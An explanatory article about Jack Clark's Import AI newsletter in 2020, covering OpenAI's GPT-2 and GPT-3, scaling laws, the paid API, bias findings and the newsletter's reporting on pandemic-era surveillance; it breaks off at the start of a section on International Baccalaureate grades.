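# Import AI in 2020: scaling laws, GPT-3 and Jack Clark's last year at OpenAI

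## The newsletter and its author at the start of 2020

Import AI is a free weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, then a technology reporter for Bloomberg News, started it in August 2016. In a typical issue he summarised a handful of new research papers, explained under the heading "Why this matters" what he thought each one meant, and closed with a very short science fiction story under the title "Tech Tales". By January 2020 he had left journalism and was policy director of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that released the text-writing system GPT-3 later that year. His 2020 issues follow the growth of very large AI systems week by week.

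The first issue of *Import AI*, dated 1 August 2016, was a single page of notes, most of them a few sentences long with a link to a paper (Clark, 2016). It had no "Why this matters" and no story. The tone was chatty, and Clark joked that the greatest achievement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to control superintelligent machines, was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection". By February 2019 the notes had grown into articles of several paragraphs, with sub-headings for method and results, and Clark had added a guest section on policy. Issue 134, from that month, also carried a sponsored notice with a discount code for an AI conference.

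### Issue 181, part by part

Clark's *Import AI 181* went out on 20 January 2020, 181 weeks after the first issue, so, judging by the numbering, he had missed one week in three and a half years. It has all the parts that readers need to recognise in the 2020 issues.

The opening item covers Synthinel-1, a set of artificial images that researchers at Duke University made to train systems that mark out buildings in aerial photographs. Training such systems normally requires people to label many real photographs by hand. The Duke group built virtual cities in CityEngine, flew a simulated camera over them and collected 2,108 images in nine building styles. The images came already labelled because the software had placed the buildings. The researchers then trained two standard networks on one collection of real photographs plus the artificial ones, and tested them on a different real collection.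 Clark reported that the artificial images "drastically" improved the results, though he gave no figures. Under "Why this matters" he predicted that many AI applications would come to rely on a small amount of real data and a much larger amount of generated data. In his headline he called this "arbitraging compute for data", meaning that a company spends money on computers instead of on collecting pictures.

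After that comes "Import A-Idea", a section Clark introduced that week and described as a weekly experiment in writing about an idea instead of a paper. The first essay was on "chiplomacy", his word for countries competing over chips through diplomacy. Clark was still running the section years later, in *Import AI 410*, but by then as an "occasional" series.

Roboticists at Queensland University of Technology asked why computer vision had advanced so much faster than robotics, and they credited common datasets, open competitions and quick publication. Robotics lacks these partly because no two runs of a physical robot are alike. The Queensland group therefore wanted researchers to compare their systems in shared simulators, and it wrote BenchBot, software that lets people access a laboratory's robots over the web. Clark added that a very large test site would cost more than any one research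 group could afford, and might be a suitable project for universities or governments working together.

The next item briefly covers AdvBox, a toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. It generates adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Clark observed that the toolkit would help both security researchers and attackers, and ended with "Let's wait and see!"

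The last of the three came from Amazon. Its researchers had trained one product-search system on queries in several languages at once, so that it treated "school shoes boys" and the Italian "scarpe ragazzo" as close in meaning. The version that covered five languages did best. Clark went on from this modest commercial result to ask whether private companies should be the only ones building such useful models at that scale, and whether anyone could imagine "publicly-funded mega-models". He did not know if governments had the incentives to build them. In two of the issue's four research items, the robots and the shopping queries, he raised a possible role for the state, though he could have discussed either paper without doing so.

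Matthew van der Merwe wrote the policy section that comes next, and Clark "(lightly)" edited it, according to the line beneath its title. Clark had described the arrangement in issue 134 as "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me". Van der Merwe worked at some stage at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Matthew van der Merwe*, his staff page at GovAI, the AI governance organisation he later joined. His manner was drier than Clark's, and he corrected himself in print. In *Import AI 176*, from December 2019, he reported an estimate that the Chinese government had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. He added that he had twice given the figure as "tens of billions" and should not have done so without better evidence.

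Van der Merwe wrote two items for issue 181. In the longer one, he explained the Windfall Clause, a Future of Humanity Institute proposal for AI companies that might one day earn profits on the scale of whole economies. A company would promise in advance to give away a share of any such profits, and the share would rise with their size. In his illustration, a firm whose profits reached between 0.1% and 1% of the world's economic output would distribute 1% of them, and a firm that reached between 1% and 10% would distribute 20%. Van der Merwe thought the clever part was that the promise costs each firm very little today, because so few will ever earn that much. He also summarised a leaked European Commission draft on AI regulation. The Commission leaned towards binding requirements for high-risk uses and was considering a ban of three to five years on face recognition in public places.

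The issue ends with "Tech Tales", which that week consisted of story ideas from imagined American schoolchildren in 2028. In one, a police surveillance drone starts to protect asylum seekers. In another, a machine that runs a chain of laundrettes complains that only the "big computers" get enough processing power to dream. Clark always listed what had prompted a story, and this list includes language models and "stories to prime language models with".

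### From reporter to policy director

Clark came to AI through trade journalism. He wrote for ZDNet and as a freelancer, then spent 19 months covering databases and cloud computing for The Register in San Francisco (Roush, 2016, *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*). In August 2014 he joined Bloomberg to cover business-technology companies such as Oracle and Dell, and later covered Google and AI. He has since said he was "the world's only neural network reporter" there.

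Clark announced his move to OpenAI in issue 4 of Import AI, in August 2016. Under the heading "OpenAI imports Jack", he wrote that he was about to become the laboratory's "Strategy and Communications Director", a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world". He promised to keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. OpenAI was then a non-profit less than a year old, with more than $1 billion in backing from Elon Musk and others, according to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving* (2016). Clark was leaving a secure job as a reporter, and Barr (2025), then his editor, recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* telling him that it was a bad idea.

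Clark's work at OpenAI shifted from communications to government. He still held his first title in April 2018. When he testified to the science committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2019, he did so as policy director. A list of participants at a Toronto meeting in December 2020, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020), gives three posts:

- policy director of OpenAI
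- co-chair of the AI Index, Stanford University's regular collection of data on AI
- non-resident research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University

He also sat among the AI experts of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

The newsletter's readership in 2020 is uncertain. The only dated figure from before that year is "more than ten thousand experts around the world", in a witness biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published on 18 April 2018. CNAS's *Jack Clark*, an undated page from a Washington think tank, gives the same number in almost the same words. That page already describes him as OpenAI's former policy director, so the number had probably been repeated for years without being updated. Far larger numbers, such as the 100,000 weekly readers in the ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*,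 date from his later career at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded after OpenAI.

### Language models and GPT-2

Much of what Clark covered in 2020 involved language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A training program compares this prediction with the word that followed, then adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to make the right word slightly more probable. It repeats this a vast number of times. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

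Compute is the computing power that all this takes, counted in arithmetic operations. A model with more parameters needs more arithmetic for each word, and a longer training text multiplies the total. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) told the House committee that OpenAI had surveyed published AI systems and found that the compute used for them had grown 300,000-fold in six years. By his figures, ordinary progress in computer chips would have yielded about a 12-fold increase over the same period. He warned that people have poor intuitions about this kind of growth, and that the flaws of AI systems could grow along with the compute.

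In January 2020, readers had GPT-2 in mind. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model on 14 February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers took only those that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted up at least modestly. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, but it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

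GPT-2's performance on tasks it had not been trained for was more surprising. In his first issue, Clark gave readers a puzzle from the Winograd Schema Challenge. If Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had given, who gave the help? He wrote that a computer would probably get this wrong. Two and a half years later, GPT-2 got 70.7% of such questions right. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 remained far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising. OpenAI's researchers expected such scores to rise with more compute and data, but in February 2019 they presented this as a hypothesis.

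OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It released a small version, then one with 345 million parameters in May, and had released a 774-million-parameter version by the time of its six-month review. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) defended this staged release as giving time to study each size before the next one came out. By December the full 1.5-billion-parameter model was in public use, and Clark's issue 176 described AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on it. In the same issue, Clark used GPT-2 to help write his "Tech Tales" story and estimated that it had written 10 to 15% of the text.

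### Reporting on one's own employer

GPT-2 also shows how awkward it was for Clark to report on a field in which his employer was a leading laboratory. He was one of seven people credited on the announcement and the third of fifteen on the report on release strategies. On the day the model came out, he discussed it with two OpenAI colleagues for an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. His item on it in issue 134, under the heading "OpenAI Bits&Pieces", opens with the first sentence of OpenAI's announcement, word for word, including its "We've trained". Instead of the "Why this matters" he gave other laboratories' papers, he wrote a paragraph on how wearing he had found the argument about GPT-2 on Twitter.

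Readers could see from the heading and the "we" that Clark worked for OpenAI, and he had told them about the job in 2016. His position also benefited them, since few writers on AI had seen first-hand how a laboratory decides whether to publish a model. The connection was less clear when OpenAI's work came up in passing. In issue 176, neither the item on AI Dungeon nor the one on BLiMP, a grammar test from New York University, mentions that GPT-2 came from Clark's employer. GPT-2 scored highest of the models the New York researchers tested, but 8 percentage points below people overall. Clark noted that they had tested only the 345-million-parameter version and that larger ones might do better, a fair point that also favoured his employer's product.

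The same thing happened in issue 181 with a writer who was not listed among OpenAI's staff authors. At the end of his item on the Windfall Clause, Van der Merwe wrote that OpenAI had "arguably" already adopted something equivalent, because its new for-profit arm capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake and passed the rest to the non-profit. The remark compliments OpenAI on a matter of policy, and OpenAI's policy director edited the section, but the item does not mention the connection.

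## Scaling laws and GPT-3: the results, the paid release and the newsletter's coverage

On 23 January 2020, three days after Clark sent out issue 181, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with measurements to support the hypothesis OpenAI's researchers had offered with GPT-2. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared the models' loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text.

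The loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. It is the average negative logarithm of that probability. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of guessing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.5 to guessing among about 12.

### The scaling laws

Almost all the models were Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2. Clark later explained in *Import AI 219* that researchers had moved to Transformers from an older design, the LSTM, because a built-in mechanism called attention helps a Transformer relate words that are far apart. Kaplan's group varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion (roughly the size of the full GPT-2) and the training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the shape of the networks, but this mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within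 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

Size, data and compute mattered a great deal. Each followed a scaling law, a measured formula for how loss falls as that quantity grows. For model size the formula is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only store the vocabulary and word positions) and $N_c$ is a constant. It holds when the model has plenty of text and training time. Multiplying $N$ by ten multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16%. A model with a loss of 3 would drop to about 2.5.

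The laws for data and compute have the same form with different exponents:

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 16% |
| Training text | 0.095 | about 20% |
| Compute, if spent in the best way | 0.050 | about 11% |

Because the exponents are small, halving the loss by increasing compute would take about a million times as much. But the gains were very regular, and the compute law held across eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end, though they accepted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A laboratory could therefore train small models to estimate how well a large one would perform before paying to train it.

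Kaplan's group also used these measurements to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with the same compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The group found that larger models learn more from each token, and advised training very large models and stopping well before the loss levels off. By their figures, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only about 1.9 times as much text.

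That advice undervalued data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They tested the rule with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their own Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same compute. Researchers still can't fully explain why such laws hold. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) describes first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings.

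### GPT-3

OpenAI did not have this correction in 2020 and built its next model on the original advice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 at the end of May. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. The paper's 31 authors included Clark and all ten people who wrote the scaling paper.

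The researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from a filtered crawl of the web, pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. That was fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for the later Chinchilla model. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or ten years of work for a machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second. The team discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but repeating the run would have cost OpenAI too much. They estimated the bug's effect and marked or withheld the results they thought it had inflated.

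Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, added a new question and let the model continue the text.

LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows why the examples help. Without them, nothing indicates that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to other continuations. GPT-3 got 86.4% right after several fill-in-the-blank examples, against 76.2% with no examples and a previous record of 68.0%. Other researchers had cited slow gains on the same test as evidence that ever larger models were "not the path forward".

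GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, when given examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned system that also answered from memory had scored 60.5%, and one that could look up documents had scored 68.0%.

The arithmetic results fit the smooth curves of the scaling paper less well. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80.2% of the time. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and scored below 10% on anything harder. Loss had fallen steadily as the models grew, so nobody could have predicted this jump from the loss curve. No model of any size could reliably reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

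The researchers also tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's writing. They gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories, with three real articles as samples of the style, and had it write articles of about 200 words. Some 80 Americans then judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% when the articles came from a deliberately bad model. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. The test favoured GPT-3 in one respect, because the model didn't have the facts behind the headlines and its errors would have been the best clue for a reader who checked. But few people check a short news item, so the result made cheap fake news a more practical worry than it had been with GPT-2.

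Clark led the paper's analysis of ethical impacts, according to its list of contributions. The analysis covered bias, the human tests and the model's broader effects. The policy researchers reported seeing a good deal of talk on online forums about misusing GPT-2 after its release, but they knew of no successful attempt. The evidence on bias was firmer. When the team prompted GPT-3 with 388 occupations, it was more likely to follow 83% of them with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. It also used words such as "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions.

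### Selling access

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta of its first commercial product, an API that let outside programs send text to a model kept on OpenAI's computers. Customers could use GPT-3 but were not given its weights, the parameter values that make up the model. This was a change from GPT-2, which OpenAI had eventually published in full.

OpenAI said in its announcement that sales would help pay for its research, and that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. It also argued that an API was safer because it could cut off a customer who misused GPT-3, but could never recall weights once they were public. The safety argument has merit, but the arrangement OpenAI considered safest also let it charge for every use.

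GPT-3's first customers included Casetext, which was using it for legal research, MessageBird, for customer service, and Quizlet, for study materials, according to a Bloomberg report repeated by Dynamically Typed, a machine learning newsletter.

On 22 September Microsoft, which had provided the computers for training GPT-3, announced an exclusive licence to the model. It could now put the model itself into its products, while other customers continued to use the API. The licence was a further departure from how GPT-2 was released, because it gave one large company privileges that nobody else could buy. Clark ran no item on it in the next four issues, 216 to 219.

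### Early reactions

Criticism of the API began within days. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at NVIDIA and the California Institute of Technology, wrote on Twitter that GPT-2 had "produced shockingly racist and sexist paragraphs without any cherry picking". Clark replied as OpenAI's policy director, and the two discussed it. Dynamically Typed linked to the exchange and concluded that OpenAI was right to admit only a few trusted partners until it had dealt with such problems. Anandkumar's example came from the older model, but Clark had overseen tests for the GPT-3 paper that found bias in the new model too, so the question was whether OpenAI should sell access before solving the problem.

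Some people who followed the field closely complained instead that GPT-3 was just a larger GPT-2. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called it "a disappointing paper" for that reason and because its few-shot scores often trailed those of fine-tuned systems. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, also wrote that GPT-3 "winds up being a scaled up GPT-2".

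Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought this was exactly why it mattered. He made the argument in an essay announced in his newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and Import AI covered it in issue 215, in September. The item has no byline, but Van der Merwe almost certainly wrote it, because it is followed directly by notices from someone who works at the Future of Humanity Institute.

As he summarised it, many people had expected diminishing returns at this size, but these had not appeared. The design was old and had known flaws, which left room for improvement. GPT-3 was expensive for an AI experiment but very cheap by the standards of military budgets, so somebody could build a much larger one. He saw this as some support for the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple networks will reach general intelligence if they are large enough and trained on varied enough data. Van der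 Merwe called the hypothesis radical and thought it had few supporters outside OpenAI, but he found it plausible. If it was right, he wrote, progress in AI would follow trends in compute.

Both sides could cite the GPT-3 paper. The sceptics were right that GPT-3 trailed the best fine-tuned systems on many tests, and the paper contained little new method. Branwen's case depended on how performance improved with compute. Brown and colleagues had extended that trend by another two orders of magnitude and found only a slight departure from the power law.

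Neither argument had much effect on the public mood that summer. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* called the beta arguably the biggest story of the week. Programmers posted demonstrations online, and The Batch's *GPT-3 Gone Wild, Covid Tech Roundup, AI for Sushi* covered one that turned short descriptions into working plugins for a graphics program. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to calm people down by tweeting that GPT-3 "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes".

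### The newsletter's coverage

Clark had been writing about large language models since the start of the year. In issue 183, from early February, he described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had paid people to judge whether its replies were sensible and specific. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for an average human and 44% for Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Clark wondered how close Meena's "deliberately naive approach to learning language" could get to human conversation. He also compared Google's decision not to offer a public demonstration with the staged release of GPT-2 and with Microsoft's DialoGPT, which came without a tool for generating text.

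By June, Clark thought the approach was maturing. Hugging Face, which makes software for language models, had published a practical guide to choosing a model's size. Clark covered the guide in *Import AI 201* and noted that it drew on OpenAI's scaling laws paper. He told readers that big models are "surprisingly efficient". He compared the moment to 2012, when a neural network's success on the ImageNet picture-recognition test set off a wave of commercial uses.

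Clark mentioned neither GPT-3 nor the API, which OpenAI had launched only days before. His deadline does not explain the omission, because the same issue opens with Microsoft's decision not to sell face recognition to American police, which Microsoft announced on the day the API came out. He left out both subjects again in *Import AI 202*. He may have been reluctant to promote his employer's product, though he had shown no such reluctance over GPT-2.

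GPT-3 appeared at the end of the month in *Import AI 203*, in an item by Van der Merwe. Branwen had used the API to produce fiction, and Van der Merwe particularly liked the Harry Potter parodies. Branwen had asked for one in the style of Ernest Hemingway, and GPT-3 then imitated Arthur Conan Doyle and P.G. Wodehouse unprompted. The item is cheerful and doesn't mention misuse or the terms of access.

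Two weeks later, Clark (2020) took up the broader question in *Import AI 205* without naming GPT-3. He asked readers to imagine that a few organisations could clone people. He thought cloning 1,000 excellent chefs might trouble nobody, but cloning 1,000 Andy Warhols would change the culture. He then replaced "clones" with "generative models", systems that produce text, images or video. The people who make such a model decide whose culture it copies, and Clark wanted them to explain the model's values and how they chose them. He admitted that the answers so far were "low-resolution". The essay generalises Anandkumar's objection, and its argument also applied to OpenAI.

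In September the newsletter covered what GPT-3 could do and how people might abuse it. In issue 214, Clark reported on a new test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which academics had written because existing tests were becoming too easy for language models. GPT-3 got 43.9% right, where guessing would give 25%, and Clark called it "quite smart for a machine, quite dumb for a human". A smaller version with 2.7 billion parameters got 25.9%, so nearly all of GPT-3's improvement over guessing on this test came with its larger size.

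In the same issue, Van der Merwe described an experiment by terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Asked directly about the QAnon conspiracy theory, GPT-3 gave fairly neutral answers. When the researchers gave it posts from a neo-Nazi forum as examples, it wrote convincing conversations between forum members. Getting such results from GPT-2 had taken hours of extra training, so few-shot learning had made propaganda easier to produce.

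Van der Merwe agreed with OpenAI that an API allowed better safeguards, but he expected other powerful models to be freely available before long. Two issues earlier, he had reported a public forecast of a 50% chance of an open model with more than 100 billion parameters by mid-2022. In his view, OpenAI's control over access gave internet platforms and researchers time to prepare, and he wanted them to use it.

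The autumn issues also covered attempts to get more out of smaller models or to control large ones. Researchers in Munich used a method called pattern-exploiting training with a model of 223 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size. It scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which GPT-3 had scored 71.8. In issue 215 Clark welcomed the result as a benefit of large experiments, because once OpenAI had shown what was possible, others had a reason to do it with fewer resources. He added, fairly, that the small system would have a narrower range of abilities. He did not mention that he had co-written the GPT-3 paper, although in the same issue he disclosed a much weaker connection to a workshop on publication norms.

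In issue 217 Clark reported that the software company Salesforce had adapted GeDi, a tool for steering language models, to work with GPT-3. GeDi uses a smaller model to raise or lower the odds of each possible next word, which can steer the larger model away from abusive text without retraining it. Clark expected many more such add-ons. The following week he covered CrowS-Pairs, a test from New York University with 1,508 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the test measures how often a model prefers that sentence. Clark passed on the researchers' warning that a company could misuse a low score to claim that its model was free of bias.

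Issue 218 also has Clark's plainest statement on scaling. NVIDIA had built a system that writes short stories using a store of facts. When it enlarged the system's language model from 124 million parameters to 8.3 billion, the share of consistent stories rose from 74.5% to 93.0%, and a measure of how well users could control the stories rose from 77.5% to 91.5%. "Bigger really does seem to be better", Clark wrote, naming GPT-2 and GPT-3 along with NVIDIA's model. NVIDIA's figures give this general claim only limited support, since they come from one system writing one kind of story. They do not conflict with the Munich result, because NVIDIA had enlarged a single design and found it better, as Kaplan's group had, while the Munich researchers had changed the method and matched a far larger model on a particular set of tasks.

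## Pandemic coverage: surveillance, automated grades and content moderation

Issue 218 has an item headed "COVID becomes a surveillance excuse", about a city in Indiana that wanted face-recognition cameras for contact tracing. Clark thought it beside the point whether the city's motive was really the virus. He predicted that by 2025 people would look back and see that the pandemic had "led to the rapid development and deployment of surveillance technologies", and he counted the Indiana plan as slight evidence for this.

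### Clark's scenario for 2025

The quoted words came from his own essay, *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020), which CSET published on 28 July. CSET was running a crowd-forecasting project called Foretell, and in *Introducing Foretell* (CSET, 2020) it had asked what technology and security would look like in 2025, now that COVID-19 had made the future more uncertain. Clark answered with a scenario in which he described 2025 as if it had already arrived, explained how it might have come about, and listed things to measure over the next year, such as the money raised by surveillance companies. In the newsletter that autumn, he turned one sentence of the scenario into a prediction.

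In Clark's scenario, governments first want cameras that can spot carriers of the virus or people standing too close together. Companies that have lost other business rush to supply them, and the money attracts computer vision researchers. Governments then use the systems to watch crowds, follow people and cars across cities, and work out who knows whom. Voters in democracies object, and their legislatures restrict the technology. China and other authoritarian states largely ignore objections, so they use it more widely, collect more data and improve it faster. They sell it cheaply to developing countries, sometimes in exchange for data. By 2025 an American notices "relatively little overt surveillance", while China has the most advanced systems.

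The first half of this story requires only that equipment bought for an emergency outlast it. The second half depends on democracies restraining themselves, and in July 2020 Clark had some reason to expect they would. Earlier that month, Van der Merwe had reported in issue 205 that Boston had banned its agencies from using face recognition. Senators had also proposed a federal ban, though Van der Merwe thought it unlikely to pass.

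China was exporting surveillance systems before the pandemic. In *Import AI 225* (Clark, 2020), Van der Merwe reported that Ugandan police were using face recognition to identify anti-government protesters, whom accurate matches would put in danger. The Chinese company Huawei had installed the camera network for a reported $126 million, equal to 30% of Uganda's health budget. President Museveni said in 2019 that 522 operators were using it to watch the capital, so COVID-19 can't explain why Uganda bought it.

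### The Indiana cameras and the Maryland robot

The Indiana city, Crown Point, wanted 24 portable cameras that would map where people gathered, alert officials to crowds and use face recognition for contact tracing, according to the Associated Press' *Indiana City Considering Cameras To Help In Contact Tracing*. Adam Graper, the city's media director, expected these uses to make the project eligible for money from the CARES Act, the federal relief law of 2020. Mayor David Uran said the main purpose was to deal with COVID, but he also mentioned "other applications that are going to be beneficial". Clark quoted neither man, though their remarks support his suspicion better than anything in his item, because they show that relief money and later uses were part of the plan from the start.

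The cameras might have been poor at contact tracing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that even the best commercial systems could have error rates as high as 50% on masked faces. Errors on that scale would cause a health department to miss people who had been exposed and alarm others who had not. The institute had tested only software from before the pandemic, so newer versions might have done better. Even if the cameras failed as a health measure, they could have worked well for watching the public, because software can map crowds without recognising anyone. At the time of the report, Crown Point was still waiting for proposals for the project.

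In issue 224, from November, Clark described a robot that University of Maryland researchers had fitted with software called SeekNet. One neural network detects people in the camera image, and a second moves the robot to get a better view when someone is only partly visible, perhaps because another person is standing in front. The researchers used the robot to check for COVID symptoms by measuring people's temperature, breathing and heart rate. This was a research demonstration, and Clark gave no figures for its accuracy.

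Clark was more interested in what would happen after the crisis. He asked whether one country would come to dominate the technology, and what Western governments would do with so many cheap and powerful tools. The robot fits the research part of his scenario, because SeekNet is a general method for getting a clear view of people that its makers happened to try on a pandemic problem. The same issue covers StressNet, a University of California system that estimates stress from thermal video of a person's face. Clark imagined governments using thermal cameras to estimate stress as well.

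### The prediction after 2025

Clark was right that governments would rush out surveillance tools and that some would keep them. He was less accurate about which countries would show restraint. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether the pandemic changed the direction of research.

Israel is one of the clearest cases of COVID-19 surveillance technology being reused. In 2021 Majd Ramlawi, a 19-year-old who served coffee in Jerusalem's Old City, received a text message accusing him of taking part in violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of people got the same text, according to *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022). Many of them, including Ramlawi, say they only lived or worked in the area. If so, the system located them correctly, but the authorities wrongly treated being nearby as proof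 of violence.

Tschider's *The Dangers of Expansive Public Health Surveillance* (2022) gives further examples from a book by David Lyon. Thailand used drones to enforce quarantine on its border with Myanmar, and then to look for people crossing illegally. Russia kept the face recognition it had introduced for the pandemic. These examples show that governments were reusing the tools by 2022, but not that they still were in 2025.

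Other governments gave their systems up:

- Norway suspended its first contact-tracing app over privacy concerns and replaced it with a design that collected much less.
- Utah switched off location tracking in its $2.75 million app after three months because so many people refused to download it, as Lee writes for the American Civil Liberties Union.
- China shut down its "itinerary code", an app that tracked whether people had been to areas with outbreaks, in December 2022. The country's phone companies said they would delete the data, Rappler reported.

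The Chinese case does not fit well with Clark's scenario, in which China embraces such technology and keeps extending it. But China did keep a separate health code in reduced form, without the red, yellow and green ratings of each person's risk, according to Asia Times. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that much of the infrastructure behind such apps remains in place in many countries and would be easy to reuse. India has already repurposed its Aarogya Setu app.

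South Korea's plans were closer to what Crown Point had in mind. In December 2021 it announced a pilot that would track infected people with face recognition and thousands of street cameras, according to Context's *Pandemic surveillance*. The project then ran into delays, as Biometric Update reported in *Can the world shake off COVID-19 biometric surveillance?*

Many contact-tracing apps were easy to abandon because they had achieved little. Fujii (2026), in *From Measurement Failure to Privacy Infrastructure*, cites an evaluation that found Australia's app made no significant contribution over six months. He argues that governments had to choose between apps that protected privacy but gave epidemiologists too little information and apps that collected more but lost the public's trust. Singapore raised the use of its app from 38.4% to 85.1% by coercion, but trust fell further. Fujii's verdict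 is probably too harsh, since he also cites British data in which each percentage-point increase in app use reduced infections by roughly 0.8% to 2.3%.

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch similarly concluded in 2021 that Europe's pandemic technology had played no key role in ending the pandemic and might make such monitoring widely accepted, as the Associated Press reported in *Group* (2021).

Some US cities also used federal pandemic relief money for surveillance unrelated to health. Cleveland's city council unanimously approved a relief spending package that included cameras, according to Governing's *Northeast Ohio Cities Spend COVID Aid on Surveillance Cameras*. Akron was considering a similar plan. Its officials had been looking for a way to pay for more police cameras for over a year, so the relief money would fund equipment they already wanted. In Indiana, South Bend's police used relief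 money to upgrade their technology and drafted a policy on face recognition, as ABC57 reported in *SBPD looking into technology upgrades including facial recognition*. These cases support Clark's point about deployment, though in his scenario governments bought cameras to fight the virus.

His claim about research is harder to test. A study that the Oxford Internet Institute announced in *Wake up call for AI* (2025) found that computer vision research almost always involves analysing people and their surroundings, and that most of the resulting patents can be used for surveillance. But the study covered papers from 1990 to 2020, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, so it documented a practice that was already common in the field.

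China's lead in this research also predated the pandemic. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) counted pre-pandemic papers. ID Tech Wire reported that researchers at Chinese organisations had contributed to 56% of those on recognising the same person across different cameras and 46% of those on counting crowds.

The scenario was least accurate about democracies. By the end of 2025 the United States was gathering biometric data, such as face scans, during visa applications, asylum processing and street encounters, according to Biometric Update's *2025 saw the quiet consolidation of America's biometric border*. Surveillance had grown as Clark feared, but officials justified each step as modernisation or efficiency, not as a response to the pandemic. The International Bar Association reports in *The evolution of surveillance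 technology* that British police doubled the number of faces they scanned with live face recognition in a year, to five million, and that Poland's parliament authorised its police to use face recognition.

Issue 205 reported the first known case of American police arresting an innocent person, a Black man in Michigan, because of a face recognition mistake. The technology spread, and by March 2026 there were at least nine documented cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

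### The International Baccalaureate's grades

Issue 205 opened with the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma taken around the world. The IB had cancelled its summer exams because of the pandemic and was calculating grades instead. Clark put the number of students at 166,000 and called the plan "a terrible idea".

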